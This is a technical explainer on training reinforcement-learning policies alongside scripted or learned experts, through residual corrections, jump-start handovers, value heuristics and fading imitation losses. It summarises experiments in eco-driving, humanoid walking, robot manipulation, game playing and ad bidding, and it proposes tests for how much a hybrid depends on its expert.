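Suppose a car is 150 m from a red light that will turn green in 15 seconds. A fuel-saving script sets the speed to 10 m/s so that the car arrives as the light changes and does not have to stop. If six cars are already waiting and each takes up 7 m, the queue ends 42 m before the light. The car reaches the queue after 10.8 seconds and has to stop.

A network can learn to slow the car earlier if it receives the positions of the other cars and meets queues in training. On empty roads the script's speed is always right, so a network trained only there learns to make no correction, and the hybrid stops at the queue as the script does. A network trained from scratch on empty roads would have no reason to slow down either. A limit on the correction can also suit light traffic but be too tight for heavy traffic, even if the network has learned what to do.

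In *Generalizing Cooperative Eco-driving via Multi-residual Task Learning*, Jayawardana, Li and colleagues (2024) added a learned correction network to a script of this kind. They trained one network for many variants of a task and gave it a description of the current variant as an input. They generated nearly 600 simulated approaches to traffic lights, with different lane lengths, lane counts, traffic flows, speed limits and signal timings. They used each approach twice, with 20% and with all of the vehicles automated, which made about 1,200 scenarios. The network also received the positions and speeds of neighbouring vehicles, which the script mostly ignores. The table gives the change relative to simulated human driving.

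| Policy | Emissions, 20% automated | Traffic throughput, 20% automated | Emissions, all automated | Traffic throughput, all automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | +64% | −35% | +96% | −68% |
| Script | +13% | −30% | −25% | −4% |
| Hybrid | −14% | +8% | −29% | +6% |

The hybrid gained most over the script when only 20% of the vehicles were automated. Most of the surrounding cars then had human drivers, whose queues and lane changes the script does not anticipate. The network trained from scratch did much worse than human drivers, so the expert clearly helped the hybrid cope with varied conditions. When random noise disturbed the accelerations, the hybrid's performance fell by 3% and the script's by 18%. But Jayawardana and colleagues do not report testing on intersections held out of training. Their results show that one network can handle many familiar variants,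 but are weaker evidence that it can handle new ones.

Jayawardana, Li and colleagues (2025) got less favourable results in a follow-up with traffic modelled on real data, *Multi-residual Mixture of Experts Learning for Cooperative Control in Multi-vehicle Systems*. They simulated nearly 5,000 scenarios at 2,573 intersections in Dallas–Fort Worth, Atlanta and Salt Lake City. They trained a new network for each city, so the results test the training method and not how well a trained network transfers between cities. An industry-standard script reduced emissions by an average of 1.6% across the three cities and two shares of automated vehicles, and the hybrid built on it reduced them by 1.7%. In Atlanta, with only automated vehicles, the hybrid reduced emissions by 2.6%, less than the script's 3.7%.

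To remedy this, they let the network choose among five scripts and add a correction to the one it picked. One of the five always outputs zero, so choosing it leaves the whole action to the network. This version reduced emissions by 5.9% to 14.4%. Early in training, the network relied mostly on a script that accelerates constantly, and later it used the constant-deceleration and zero scripts more. The study did not test a version without the zero script, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from switching the expert off and how much from having several experts.

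### Practice only near the expert's path

The better the expert, the less practice the hybrid gets at recovering from mistakes. Suppose a driving script leaves its lane once in 1,000 trips. In 20,000 training trips, the hybrid has about 20 chances to learn how to get back. A network trained from scratch leaves the lane thousands of times before it learns to stay in it. The hybrid may well drive better than that network on dry roads but worse on ice, where the car slides out of its lane under any policy.

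In *Residual Compliant Policy*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to push and flip boxes and cubes, using random disturbances to give it practice it would otherwise have missed. The base policy was a frozen network trained on a few demonstrations and computer-generated variations of them. While training a correction to this policy in simulation, they varied the object's position, mass and friction, and sometimes knocked it out of place.

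They then ran 40 hard trials on a real robot, with an object at a position or angle outside the training range, a shove during the movement, or a heavier and more slippery object. The base succeeded in 35 trials and the hybrid in all 40. If the two were equally good, one policy would have all five failures only about 5% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that a hybrid can generalise further than its base. Some of the changes were less new to the correction network than to the base, because the network had been trained with shoves and different masses.

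### Corrections that fit one version of the script

In the example of the cart in the wind, the network learned to add −0.1 m at every step, which fully corrected the original script. Suppose an engineer later adds the same −0.1 m to the script. The new script would be perfect on its own, but the network still adds its −0.1 m, so together they correct for the wind twice. The cart comes to rest 0.2 m on the other side of its target, as far off as it was with the original script alone.

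A bug fix, a new gain or a change of units can have the same effect, so it is safest to store and test a network with the exact version of the script it trained on. Frozen networks have this problem too. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes an adapter that different families of robot policies can share, but only if their states and actions follow compatible conventions and suitable trained adapter weights are available.

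Replacing the base policy can work if the old and new versions act alike. Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement*, recorded 30 human demonstrations for each of five tasks on a real robot arm and replayed the same actions in a simulator. They trained one base policy on the real camera images and another on the simulated ones. They trained the correction network only with the simulated base, then added it to the base trained on real images without further training. Success rose from 42% to 76% across 100 real trials. The corrections learned for one base mostly suited the other because both had learned from the same actions.

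Kim and colleagues' network also receives the base's current action. With that input, a network for the cart could in principle detect that the script already commands −0.1 m at the target and add nothing. It could learn this only if the script varied during training, because a single script's command never changes independently of the cart's position. Randomly changing the script's gains and offsets between episodes would be an easy way to provide this variation.

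### An expert that the finished system cannot run

In a simulator, a scripted expert can read the exact position of a socket. On a real robot, a camera may estimate the position with an error of 3 mm, so the script aims 3 mm to the side. A network trained only on corrections of 0.5 mm can't correct this error. Other experts need a model of the environment. Silver and colleagues' pushing planner, for example, searches in a copy of the simulator, and no such copy exists for a real table.

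The network's own inputs can cause the same problem, and Kim and colleagues measured the effect. One of their comparison methods trained the correction with information available only in simulation, then taught a second network to imitate it from camera images. It succeeded in 46% of the real trials, barely more than the base alone. Their own network used object positions, which software can estimate from images. During training, they added noise to these positions and sometimes replaced them with zeros, to prepare the network for moments when the tracking software loses the object. Without the zeros, success fell from 76% to 58%. For the same reason, it makes sense to run a script on realistic, imperfect inputs while the network trains.

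The expert's computing time can be just as limiting. The walking controller in *Residual MPC* must produce a command every 10 milliseconds, and a single processor thread needs 3 to 5 milliseconds for each one. A processor three times slower would miss most deadlines, and the robot would have to repeat old commands, which the network never had to correct in training. The expert usually takes more computing time than the network. In Kim and colleagues' system, the base policy takes about 140 milliseconds to produce a sequence of actions, while the correction takes about 0.06 milliseconds.

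### What an expert carries over to new conditions

An expert can also help a policy generalise. In the cart example, the expert controller depends only on the distance to the target, so it works wherever the target is. A network trained from scratch on targets between 0 and 1 m could output almost anything for a target at 50 m. The hybrid would still reach that target, provided a bound keeps the network's correction small.

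*Residual MPC* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, October 2025) is the best demonstration of this on a complex machine, the MIT Humanoid robot. The expert is a model-predictive controller that plans 12 steps ahead and finds the contact forces and joint movements that best follow the commanded speed. It needs a fixed schedule of when each foot touches the ground.

The network adds a correction to the torques that the controller sends to the leg joints:

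`torque = controller torque + 0.1 · network torque`

Training ran the controller 100 times per simulated second for up to 2,048 copies of the robot at once. Jeon and colleagues made this practical by rewriting the controller to run on a graphics processor. Even so, a thousand training updates took three to four hours, compared with half an hour for a network trained from scratch.

The hybrid widened the range of speeds that the robot could follow accurately, by about 78% for walking forwards and backwards, 12% for sideways movement and 9% for turning. It also stopped the knees from colliding in fast turns, a problem that the controller's model leaves out. The network trained from scratch reached similar speeds, but by making the robot tap its feet rapidly and glide across the floor. Jeon and colleagues think that this gait exploits errors in the simulator and would probably fail on a real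 robot. On this task, the hybrid benefited from staying close to the controller's states throughout training, which kept it from learning that gait.

#### New gaits and uneven ground

Jeon and colleagues trained the hybrid only on flat ground, with a single walking rhythm. They then changed the controller's step timing so that both feet were sometimes on the ground together, or both in the air. The controller alone could not walk stably with these gaits, but the hybrid could. The hybrid also crossed rough and stepped ground, where the controller alone soon fell. When the hybrid's feet caught on the steps, the researchers raised the controller's foot height setting from 7.5 to 15 cm, and the hybrid cleared the steps without retraining.

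Changing the script ruined the result for the cart but not here, probably because the new timetable and foot height changed where and when the feet should land, so the correction for a badly timed landing remained useful. The engineer's −0.1 m adjustment, in contrast, duplicated a correction the network was already making.

Jeon and colleagues measured how closely the network's torques aligned with the controller's, on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (exactly opposite), and found values close to −1 around the moments when a foot lands or lifts off. The controller plans for the whole foot to land flat at a scheduled time, while the hybrid learned to roll from heel to toe. The network's corrections make sense only in combination with the torques they oppose, so the hybrid still depends on its controller.

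The network's only information about the controller is the foot timetable and a single number that rates the controller's current plan. An earlier version also received the controller's torques and predictions but transferred less reliably to another simulator and to the real robot, because those quantities depended on details of the training simulator. Kim and colleagues' network receives the base's action and still transferred well, perhaps because they took care to make the simulated and real bases act alike.

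Jeon and colleagues describe the gait and terrain tests without giving success rates, and they did not run the network trained from scratch under the same conditions. Training included random disturbances, which can make a network robust without any expert. The tests therefore show that the hybrid generalised much better than its controller, but not how much the controller contributed to that generalisation. On the real robot, the hybrid walked forwards and sideways and turned, but the researchers avoided tests that might damage the hardware.

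### Learning a new task from one demonstration

The clearest evidence on where a hybrid stops generalising comes from a study whose base policy was learned rather than hand-written. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (August 2026), Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues started from π0.5, a general-purpose robot model that takes camera images and written instructions. The model never succeeded on ten long simulated tasks, such as putting two coffee pots on a stove. After training on one human demonstration of each task, it succeeded in 33.5% of attempts. It usually went to the right objects in the right order, but gripped or aligned them badly.

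The researchers then froze the model and trained a small network on top of it, a method they call MIDAS. The network takes the frozen model's proposed sequence of ten actions and outputs the sequence to execute. To train the network, they sampled 16 alternatives from it, added the frozen model's proposal, and kept the eight sequences with the highest critic scores. They then improved these eight by taking 30 small steps along the critics' gradient, and trained the network to copy the best result. Average success rose to 91.2%.

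#### Why the network outputs a complete action

Kowshik and colleagues let the network replace the proposal entirely because a fixed bound would allow the same size of change in every state, whether the proposal was good or bad. To check whether the right actions lay far from the model's proposals, they examined one critical moment in a task where the proposals failed and the network's action succeeded. The network's action was 4.5 away from the nearest proposal, while steering the model's noise produced actions within about 0.02 of the proposals. Spread evenly over the 70 numbers in a sequence, a distance of 4.5 means a difference of about 0.54 in each number, which is large if the numbers run from −1 to 1.

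That is a single moment, however, and a bounded correction did almost as well overall. DICE-RL, a similar method whose corrections cannot exceed 0.5, averaged 89.3% on the same ten tasks. It did clearly worse on one of three kitchen tasks, and Kowshik and colleagues suspect the reason is that it did not store its successful attempts separately for extra practice. On a real two-armed robot, they reintroduced a limit, keeping each joint within 0.2 radians of the proposal. After five to six hours of practice, success rose from 40% to 67% on one task and from 27% to 80% on another, with 15 trials each.

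#### Which changes the hybrid could handle

Kowshik and colleagues then changed the simulated tasks without further training. The table gives average success rates in percent before and after each change.

| Change | Tasks | Frozen model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction reworded | 10 | 33.5 → 34.7 | 91.2 → 90.2 |
| Colours, textures or sizes of objects | 5 | 38.9 → 31.3 | 88.7 → 82.0 |
| Shape of an object | 4 | 25.8 → 6.3 | 92.5 → 29.0 |
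| Two objects exchange places | 5 | 38.9 → 0 | 88.7 → 0 |
| A different kind of object | 1 | 37.3 → 0 | 98.7 → 2.0 |

New wording and colours made little difference to either policy. The network gets its information about the scene from the frozen model's internal features, so its robustness to these changes probably comes from that model's earlier training. A hybrid built on a script can only be as robust as the vision software that supplies its inputs.

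The average for new shapes combines very different results. With a different bowl, which the robot could grip in much the same way, the hybrid still succeeded in 90.7% of attempts. On two tasks with soup cans, where the new shape needed a different grip, its success rate fell below 3%. When two objects swapped places, the robot had to approach from another direction or handle them in another order, and neither policy ever succeeded.

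A milder test moved objects a short distance from their usual places. On three tasks, the hybrid succeeded in 63.6% of attempts when objects were moved up to 5 cm, 35.6% at up to 10 cm and 14.2% at up to 20 cm. The same model trained on 50 demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning, reached 79.3%, 63.3% and 24.7% at the same distances.

#### Why new strategies stayed hard

Kowshik and colleagues tested whether the small network's size caused this gap by training the full model on 50 successful runs of the hybrid. The full model was even less robust than the hybrid, so network size was not the cause. The hybrid's runs stayed in a narrow region around the one demonstration, while the 50 human demonstrations covered a much wider range of states.

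On two of the tasks, the researchers continued training with objects up to 5 cm from their usual places, and widened the range to 10 and then 20 cm whenever success passed 60%. For displacements of up to 10 cm, success on the coffee-pot task rose from 22.7% to 75.3%, about the same as with 50 demonstrations. Success on the soup task rose only from 14.0% to 28.7%, compared with 68.7% with 50 demonstrations.

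This works because each step is close to something the robot can already do. Small steps may not lead to a new grip or a new order of movements, so the critics may never get a first success to learn from. On a long dishwasher-loading task, the base policy never succeeded, and neither did any method that started from it. The hybrid might eventually have learned the scenes with exchanged objects if it had been trained on them, but it would have started from the same 0% success rate. Kowshik and colleagues suggest that each distinct strategy may need its own demonstration. For a script, the equivalent would be a hand-written routine for each one.

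### Testing for dependence

Three comparisons can show how much a hybrid depends on its expert. They use a set of familiar tasks and several shifted tasks, which the designer chooses in advance and excludes from training, like the held-out opponents in Tank Trouble. Each shifted task should change one thing. At least one change should leave the expert's plan valid, such as making a block heavier, and at least one should break an assumption in the script, such as adding an obstacle that the script ignores.

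1. **Score the expert, the hybrid and a network trained from scratch on every task.** The network needs the same inputs, training conditions and number of training steps as the hybrid. If the expert is slow, as the humanoid's controller was, a second comparison after equal computing time is also worth making.
2. **Swap in a different expert of equal skill.** The second expert should succeed about as often as the first but act differently, for example by approaching from the other side. If it were weaker, the hybrid's score could drop for that reason alone. The first run keeps the trained network as it is, which tests whether the corrections fit only one script. A second run trains a new network on the new expert, which tests how much the choice of expert matters.
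3. **Remove the expert.** In a weighted average, this means setting the expert weight w to 0. With a gate, the network acts in every state, and with a logit bonus, the bonus becomes zero. If the expert's action is an input to the network, the designer can replace it with its average value.

Jayawardana and colleagues' 2025 results show why the second run of the swap test is useful. With a new network trained for each script, the hybrids cut emissions by an average of 1.7% with the industry-standard script, 1.9% with a model of ordinary human driving, and almost nothing with a script that always brakes gently. On its own, the standard script cuts emissions more than the human-driving model, yet the two hybrids did about equally well. This is not a full swap test, because the scripts differ in skill and a better base can also produce a better hybrid, as it did for Gong and colleagues.

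The following table uses **invented numbers** to show how to read the three tests together. Each number is a success rate, in percent, over 400 episodes for a robot that pushes a block. The hybrid adds a bounded correction to the script.

| Policy | Familiar tasks | Heavier block | New obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert alone | 70 | 60 | 20 |
| Hybrid with the first expert | 95 | 85 | 25 |
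| Network trained from scratch | 90 | 55 | 60 |
| Second expert alone | 70 | 60 | 20 |
| Same trained network on the second expert | 55 | 45 | 15 |
| New network trained on the second expert | 94 | 84 | 26 |
| First expert removed from the hybrid | 4 | 3 | 2 |

On familiar tasks, the hybrid looks like the best choice. With the heavier block, the hybrid loses 10 points, while the network trained from scratch loses 35. The script's plan still works with that block, and the hybrid benefits from it.

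The ranking reverses when the obstacle is present. The hybrid scores 35 points less than the network trained from scratch and only 5 points more than its expert, a difference that could be chance with 400 episodes each. The network trained from scratch had the same inputs and training, so the information needed to avoid the obstacle was available. The hybrid probably either stayed too close to the script's path in training or has a bound too small for a detour. If the network trained from scratch had also scored about 25, the inputs or the training conditions would be the first thing to check.

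In the swap test, the network trained on the first expert lowers the second expert's success rate from 70% to 55%, so its corrections suit only the first expert. A new network trained on the second expert does as well as the original hybrid. Either expert therefore works, but the network needs retraining whenever the expert changes substantially.

The last row means less than it seems to, because a network that has learned only small corrections can't push a block by itself, so almost any bounded sum will score near zero without its expert. A gentler test is to multiply the script's command by 0.9, then 0.8 and so on, and record where performance begins to fall. Removing the expert is more informative when the network outputs complete actions. In one of Kowshik and colleagues' tests, a network trained without the model's proposal as an input did nearly as well as the standard version. It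 still needed the frozen model's internal features to interpret the camera images, so a designer who wants to remove a base should test its actions and its features separately.

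## Removing the expert, or the network, after training

A finished system may have to run without its expert, for example because the expert reads variables that exist only in a simulator. The designer has to plan for this before training, because a network that has learned only small corrections can't act alone, as the removal test shows. The network must learn to produce complete actions, and the expert's help must end early enough to leave time for training without it. The designer can also use the network to help tune the expert, then delete the network.

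### Handing over partway through an episode

Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, let the expert play the first part of each episode and the learner play the rest:

1. Measure how many steps the expert needs on average to finish the task, and divide this number into n equal stages.
2. Begin each training episode with h steps by the expert, where h starts one stage short of the full number.
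3. Let the learner play the remaining steps, and train it on the data.
4. Test the pair at regular intervals. When its average score comes close to its previous best, shorten h by one stage.
5. Continue until h is zero and the learner plays whole episodes.

In Silver and colleagues' Expert Explore, control could change at every step. Here the expert keeps control for consecutive steps, so it can pick up a hook before handing over control.

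In the earlier example of 20 choices among four moves, random play needed 1.1 trillion episodes to find the one rewarded sequence. Suppose an expert makes each choice correctly 91% of the time, and so completes the sequence in about 15% of episodes. When the expert makes the first 19 choices, it gets them all right in about one episode in six, and the learner needs four of those episodes on average to find the last move. The expert then makes only the first 18 choices, and the learner has to find just the 19th move because it has already learned the 20th. Working backwards to the first move takes about 230 episodes in total. A neural network would need more, because it would have to repeat each success many times.

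#### The guarantee and its assumption

Uchendu and colleagues cite a 1993 proof that, on tasks like this one, simple random exploration can need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of steps H. They prove that with a suitable expert, the gap between the learned policy's return and the best possible return obeys

`gap ≤ constant · C · H^2.5 · √S · A / √T`

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the amount of data. If S stays the same, doubling H multiplies the data that this bound requires by 32. In the example, doubling the number of choices multiplies the data that random play needs by 1.1 trillion. (The proof covers a simplified version that trains only the step right after the handover.)

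The number C comes from an assumption about coverage. For every state s and every step h,

`P(best policy is in s at step h) / P(expert is in s at step h) ≤ C`

The expert must therefore reach the states that the best policy visits, but it does not have to act well in them. In the example, C is about 6.

This assumption is hard for a script to meet. A deterministic script always follows the same path from a fixed starting state in a deterministic simulator. If the best policy leaves that path, the script's probability there is zero, so no finite C exists. For the script that always moves a gripper past the left side of a post, the theorem gives no guarantee about the better route on the right. Varying the starting positions and adding a little noise widens the coverage, but mostly close to the original path.

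#### Results in 2022

All the guides in these experiments were trained networks, and all the tasks were simulated. Jump start was most useful when good data were scarce. On one grasping task, a guide that had learned from 20 demonstrations succeeded in 19% of attempts, and a new network trained with its help reached 91%. The same algorithm never succeeded when it had no guide and the demonstrations were placed in its replay buffer instead. With 200 demonstrations, both methods reached 92%. On a maze task, jump start raised the score from 16 to 82 when the guide had learned from 100,000 recorded steps, but made almost no difference with a million. On a door-opening task with the full set of recordings, it lowered the score from 50 to 29.

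In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues found that jump start did poorly on ten Atari games. This may be because many of these games award points throughout and have no single goal that an expert could move the agent towards.

### Using the expert's value instead of its actions

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, give the learner an estimate v(s) of the return to expect from each state, and leave the choice of action to the learner. They change the reward and the discount factor:

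`new reward = r + (1 - λ) · γ · v(s′)`

`new discount = λ · γ`

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the new discount is 0.94. The learner plans roughly 17 steps ahead instead of 100 and uses v to estimate the rewards after that. During training λ rises to 1, which removes v from the formula and restores the original problem.

For a scripted expert, one can obtain v by running the script, recording the return that followed each state, and fitting a network to these returns. At λ = 0, the learner's best action is then the one with the highest r + γ · v(s′), which the rollout test would also choose. As λ rises, the learner can find improvements that require changing several actions in a row.

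The drawback is that the learner is biased toward states where v is high. Adding a constant to v changes nothing, so only the differences between states matter. Even a v that correctly gives the values of a poor policy can lead the learner to the wrong behaviour. In a ten-state example, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan show that this happens with the values of a short-sighted policy at λ = 0.5, while the values of a random policy work well. The random policy earns less from the starting state, but its values rise along the best route.

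The experiments used SAC, with 30 random seeds per task. On a reaching task with sparse rewards, v was a hand-written formula based on the distance from the robot's fingertip to the target. SAC struggled on its own and when the formula was used to change only the reward, but it learned the task quickly when the discount factor was changed too. On a simulated hopping robot, performance fell when λ was above 0.98, so the shorter horizon itself was part of the benefit. On a swimming robot, the method may have settled on a worse final behaviour.

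### An imitation loss that fades

A simpler method lets the network act alone from the start and adds a penalty for disagreeing with the expert:

`loss = reinforcement learning loss - η · log p(expert's move)`

Here p is the network's probability for the action the expert would have taken in the same state. The designer lowers the weight η to zero during training. With continuous actions, the squared distance between the network's action and the expert's can replace the logarithm.

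If η never reaches zero, the network permanently copies some of the expert's mistakes. Suppose a state offers two moves, and the expert's move earns Δ less than the other. The network then maximises

`(1 - p) · Δ + η · log(p)`

which peaks at p = η/Δ. With Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, even a perfectly trained network makes the worse move half of the time. If η is 0.1 or more, it always does. The strength of this loss is easy to get wrong, which may be why the training-only version in Tank Trouble lowered the win rate.

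*Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) used a fading loss on 30 tasks in a simulated 3D world. The teacher was a small trained network, and the learner was a larger one. The learner matched the teacher's final score with about a tenth as much training. The loss's weight had fallen to almost nothing after 2 billion frames, and the learner went on to score 56.9, compared with the teacher's 39.7.

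In recent experiments with language models, training worked better when guidance ended before training did. In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026), keeping the weight on guidance constant made progress stop early. Reducing the weight to zero by step 200, before training ended, gave a higher final reward than reaching zero only at the last step. *RISE-RL* (2026) reports that a model with permanent guidance fell 2.8 points from its peak score on writing tasks, while a model whose guidance ended early kept improving.

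#### A separate weight for each state

A script is usually right in some states and wrong in others, so a single η is too low where the script is right and too high where it is wrong. *Soft Action Priors* (Centa and Preux, 2023) learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every state. The learner receives a bonus, scaled by this weight, for moves the teacher favours. Training adjusts the weight so that the bonus accounts for the critic's prediction errors on the real task, and the weight tends to fall where the advice doesn't fit the rewards.

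The test used a thousand small grid worlds with trained teachers, whose advice was replaced with deliberately bad advice in a few important states. A script fails in a similar way, because it gives the same wrong answer every time it reaches the same state. The teachers had met about 130 different states on average in their own training, but bad advice in just three made imitation with a fixed weight worse than having no teacher. With three bad states, the adaptive version still learned faster than a learner without a teacher. Its average weight was 0.30 in the bad states and 0.43 in the others, so it reduced the influence of the bad advice without removing it.

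On five simulated robots, imitation with a fixed weight usually copied the teacher quickly and then got worse, and on two robots it made no progress. The adaptive version beat ordinary PPO on four of the five. Centa and Preux suggest hard-coded bots as future teachers but did not test any. A script that outputs a single move would first need to assign probabilities to all moves, for example by giving its choice 0.9 and dividing the remaining 0.1 among the others, because otherwise the bonus contains the logarithm of zero.

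### Apprentice: code that demonstrates and then judges

*APPRENTICE* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter language model to play nine browser games from screenshots, using a keyboard and mouse. As of November 2026, this is the most thorough test of scripted experts used only during training. Each game has its own scripted expert, which reads the exact positions of objects from the game's memory, information the trained model cannot access.

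The scripts first recorded 25 successful runs of each of 45 tasks, and the model learned to imitate them. The right action in 93% of the recorded steps was to do nothing, so a model that weighted all steps equally would have learned mostly to wait. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave less weight to waiting steps far from any key press.

In the second stage the model played by itself, and the script gave its own action for every state the model reached. The model trained on these actions directly. It also sampled several alternatives and received a reward of 1 for an action with the same effect as the script's, −0.5 for an invalid one and 0 for anything else. Mistakes counted more in critical states. To find these, a simulator played the opposite of the script's move for n steps in a row and then let the script take over. The fewer wrong moves the script could recover from, the more weight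 the state received.

The table gives success rates in percent.

| Game | Script | Untrained model | After demonstrations | After judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 100.0 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 77.5 |
| Doodle Jump | 100.0 | 2.5 | 32.5 | 45.0 |
| Orchard Match-3 | 96.2 | 0.0 | 27.5 | 45.0 |
| Chrome Dino | 74.4 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 90.0 |
| Cubefield | 100.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 82.5 |
| Edge Surf | 76.7 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 60.0 |
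| NS-Shaft | 100.0 | 15.0 | 60.0 | 90.0 |
| Run 3 | 89.9 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Temple Run 2 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 17.5 |
| Overall | 93.0 | 4.7 | 43.3 | 57.8 |

The best of four much larger models, Qwen3.5-397B, succeeded in 18.1% of episodes. Those models were not trained on the games, so the comparison shows the value of training more than that of this particular method. On the one slow puzzle game, Orchard Match-3, Qwen3.5-397B won 92.5% of the time, twice as often as the trained model.

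The student scored higher than its expert only on Chrome Dino, and that result is doubtful. Zhou and colleagues tested the student on eight episodes of every task but ran the script on each task until it had 25 successes or 50 attempts, so tasks the script often failed count for more in its average. In any case, the second stage rewards the student for agreeing with the script, not for succeeding in the game, so the student has no incentive to find better play. An obvious addition would be a final stage that uses the game's own reward.

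The second stage was also fragile. When Zhou and colleagues removed any one of the direct imitation, the sampled rewards or the extra weight on critical states, overall success fell from 43.3% at the start of the stage to between 28.1% and 40.6%. With direct imitation alone, success on Chrome Dino fell from 65% to zero.

### What goes wrong when the help ends

Agarwal and colleagues used a teacher network trained for 400 million frames. Each learner trained for 10 million frames and lost the teacher's help after 6 million. Several learners then got worse, including one whose imitation loss was reduced gradually, and the drop was severe when the critic was trained on one-step targets. A likely reason is that the imitation loss can keep a network's actions good while its value estimates are still wrong, and once the loss is gone, those estimates alone determine the actions. Only one method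 outperformed the teacher, in 75% of runs. It trained first on the teacher's stored data, then imitated the teacher in states the learner reached, and it used multi-step targets.

Ending the teacher's help abruptly is not always harmful. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025), the learner reached its teacher's level by about episode 20 whether the imitation loss shrank by 25% per training interval or stopped after three intervals, while PPO alone needed about 110 episodes. Training can also collapse if the help continues. *Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes long training runs of a language model in which the teacher's help was not faded out. Nearly all the training samples eventually came from the teacher, and the model's outputs became extremely random.

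A learner may also have improved only because it still had the expert's help. *Phase-Aware Guidance Injection for Recurrent MAPPO in Assembly-Line Disruption Recovery* (2026) tested a production-line controller with recorded advice from a rule-based teacher. When all of this advice was withheld during testing, the controller performed about as well as one without guidance.

The remaining failures come from states that the expert avoids. In NS-Shaft, a character descends by dropping from platform to platform. After learning only from demonstrations, Zhou and colleagues' model walked off an edge, kept waiting while it fell, and landed on spikes. The expert script almost never fell like that, so its recordings contained no examples of recovery. After the model practised in states it had reached through its own mistakes, it steered to a safe ledge.

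#### A rule for reducing the help

Some methods already tie the help to the reward. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) uses a large trained model as the teacher and sets the number of times per episode that the learner may consult it:

`calls = max( N_min, N_max · exp(-κ · rise in average reward) )`

The teacher is available while the learner is stuck and is removed soon after the learner starts to improve. In *RISE-RL*, an automatic rule based on reward performed as well as or better than a hand-set schedule.

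However, a score earned with help can hide a weak learner. With jump start, the combined score is high at first because the expert plays nearly the whole episode. Testing the learner alone on whole episodes doesn't work either, because it has practised only the ending and would score zero until the help is almost gone. The fairest test starts from the states where the learner takes over, which are the handover states for jump start and the task's normal starting states for the other methods.

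1. At regular intervals, save 100 such states. Let the learner finish from each one alone, without exploration noise, and let the expert finish from the same states.
2. If the learner succeeds in at least 10% of them and is no more than 5 points behind the expert, reduce the help by a quarter. The help is h in jump start, η in an imitation loss and 1 − λ in heuristic guidance.
3. If the learner's success rate has dropped by more than 10 points since the last reduction, restore the network saved before that reduction and the previous level of help.
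4. In all other cases, continue training at the same level.
5. When the help is below a tenth of its original level, end it and continue training on the task's own reward.

None of these studies tested this exact rule, and the numbers are only starting points. A strict standard for advancing the learner seems sensible. When Uchendu and colleagues let the learner advance with a score up to 15% below its best, its final average on a maze task was 54, compared with 70 for tolerances of 0% and 5%. However, they ran each setting only once.

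It also makes sense, from the start of training, to run perhaps one episode in ten without the expert's help, so that the learner practises in states the expert avoids. If the learner still performs much worse than the expert after long training, it may lack information that the expert reads from the simulator, and more training will not supply it.

### Keeping the script and deleting the network

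*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng et al., 2023) improved a script that bids for advertising space on Meta's platforms, using a formula with about two dozen adjustable numbers. During training, the script set the average bid, one network set how much the bids varied around it, and another network served as the critic. Afterwards, the researchers deleted both networks and installed only the new numbers.

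This differs from the walking robot of Kasaei and colleagues, whose network changes the script's parameters at every step and must therefore stay. It also requires a differentiable script, which a residual doesn't, because training follows the slope of the script's output with respect to its own parameters. For the cart in the wind, an engineer could add a constant to the formula:

`u = -k(x - x*) + d`

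Training can move d from 0 to −0.1, and the finished controller is still one line long. For the game bot's health threshold of 30, the slope is zero almost everywhere, so a search like the one by Bosio and colleagues is a better way to tune the threshold.

Korenkevych and colleagues trained only on recorded data because a poorly trained bidder could lose millions of dollars within hours. They randomly varied the script's bids by about 5% on a small share of traffic, which made those bids about 0.5% less effective, and logged 200,000 week-long campaigns. The learning algorithm penalised high value estimates for bids unlike the recorded ones. In a simulator, training became unstable when this penalty was too small, and the script barely changed when it was too large.

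In two comparisons with the original script, each lasting a week and covering about 50 billion ad displays, the new numbers improved the main performance measure by 0.17% and 0.16%, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. The gain is small, but the script was already highly tuned. If the noisy bids ran on 1% of traffic for two weeks, a gain of 0.17% on all traffic would make up the loss from the experiment in about ten hours.

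Deleting the network is better when people have to check or explain the decisions. An auditor can compare two dozen old numbers with their new values, and existing limits and tests still apply. Deleting it also suits systems with tight deadlines, because the tuned script runs as fast as the old one. The critic exists only during training, so it can use information that the finished system lacks. Korenkevych and colleagues gave their critic more inputs than the script has.

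However, the tuned script can't respond to those extra inputs or do anything else its formula doesn't allow. If rollouts reveal better actions that no parameter setting can produce, an engineer can add a term to the formula, as with d for the cart. If nobody can write such a term, the engineer has to keep the network.
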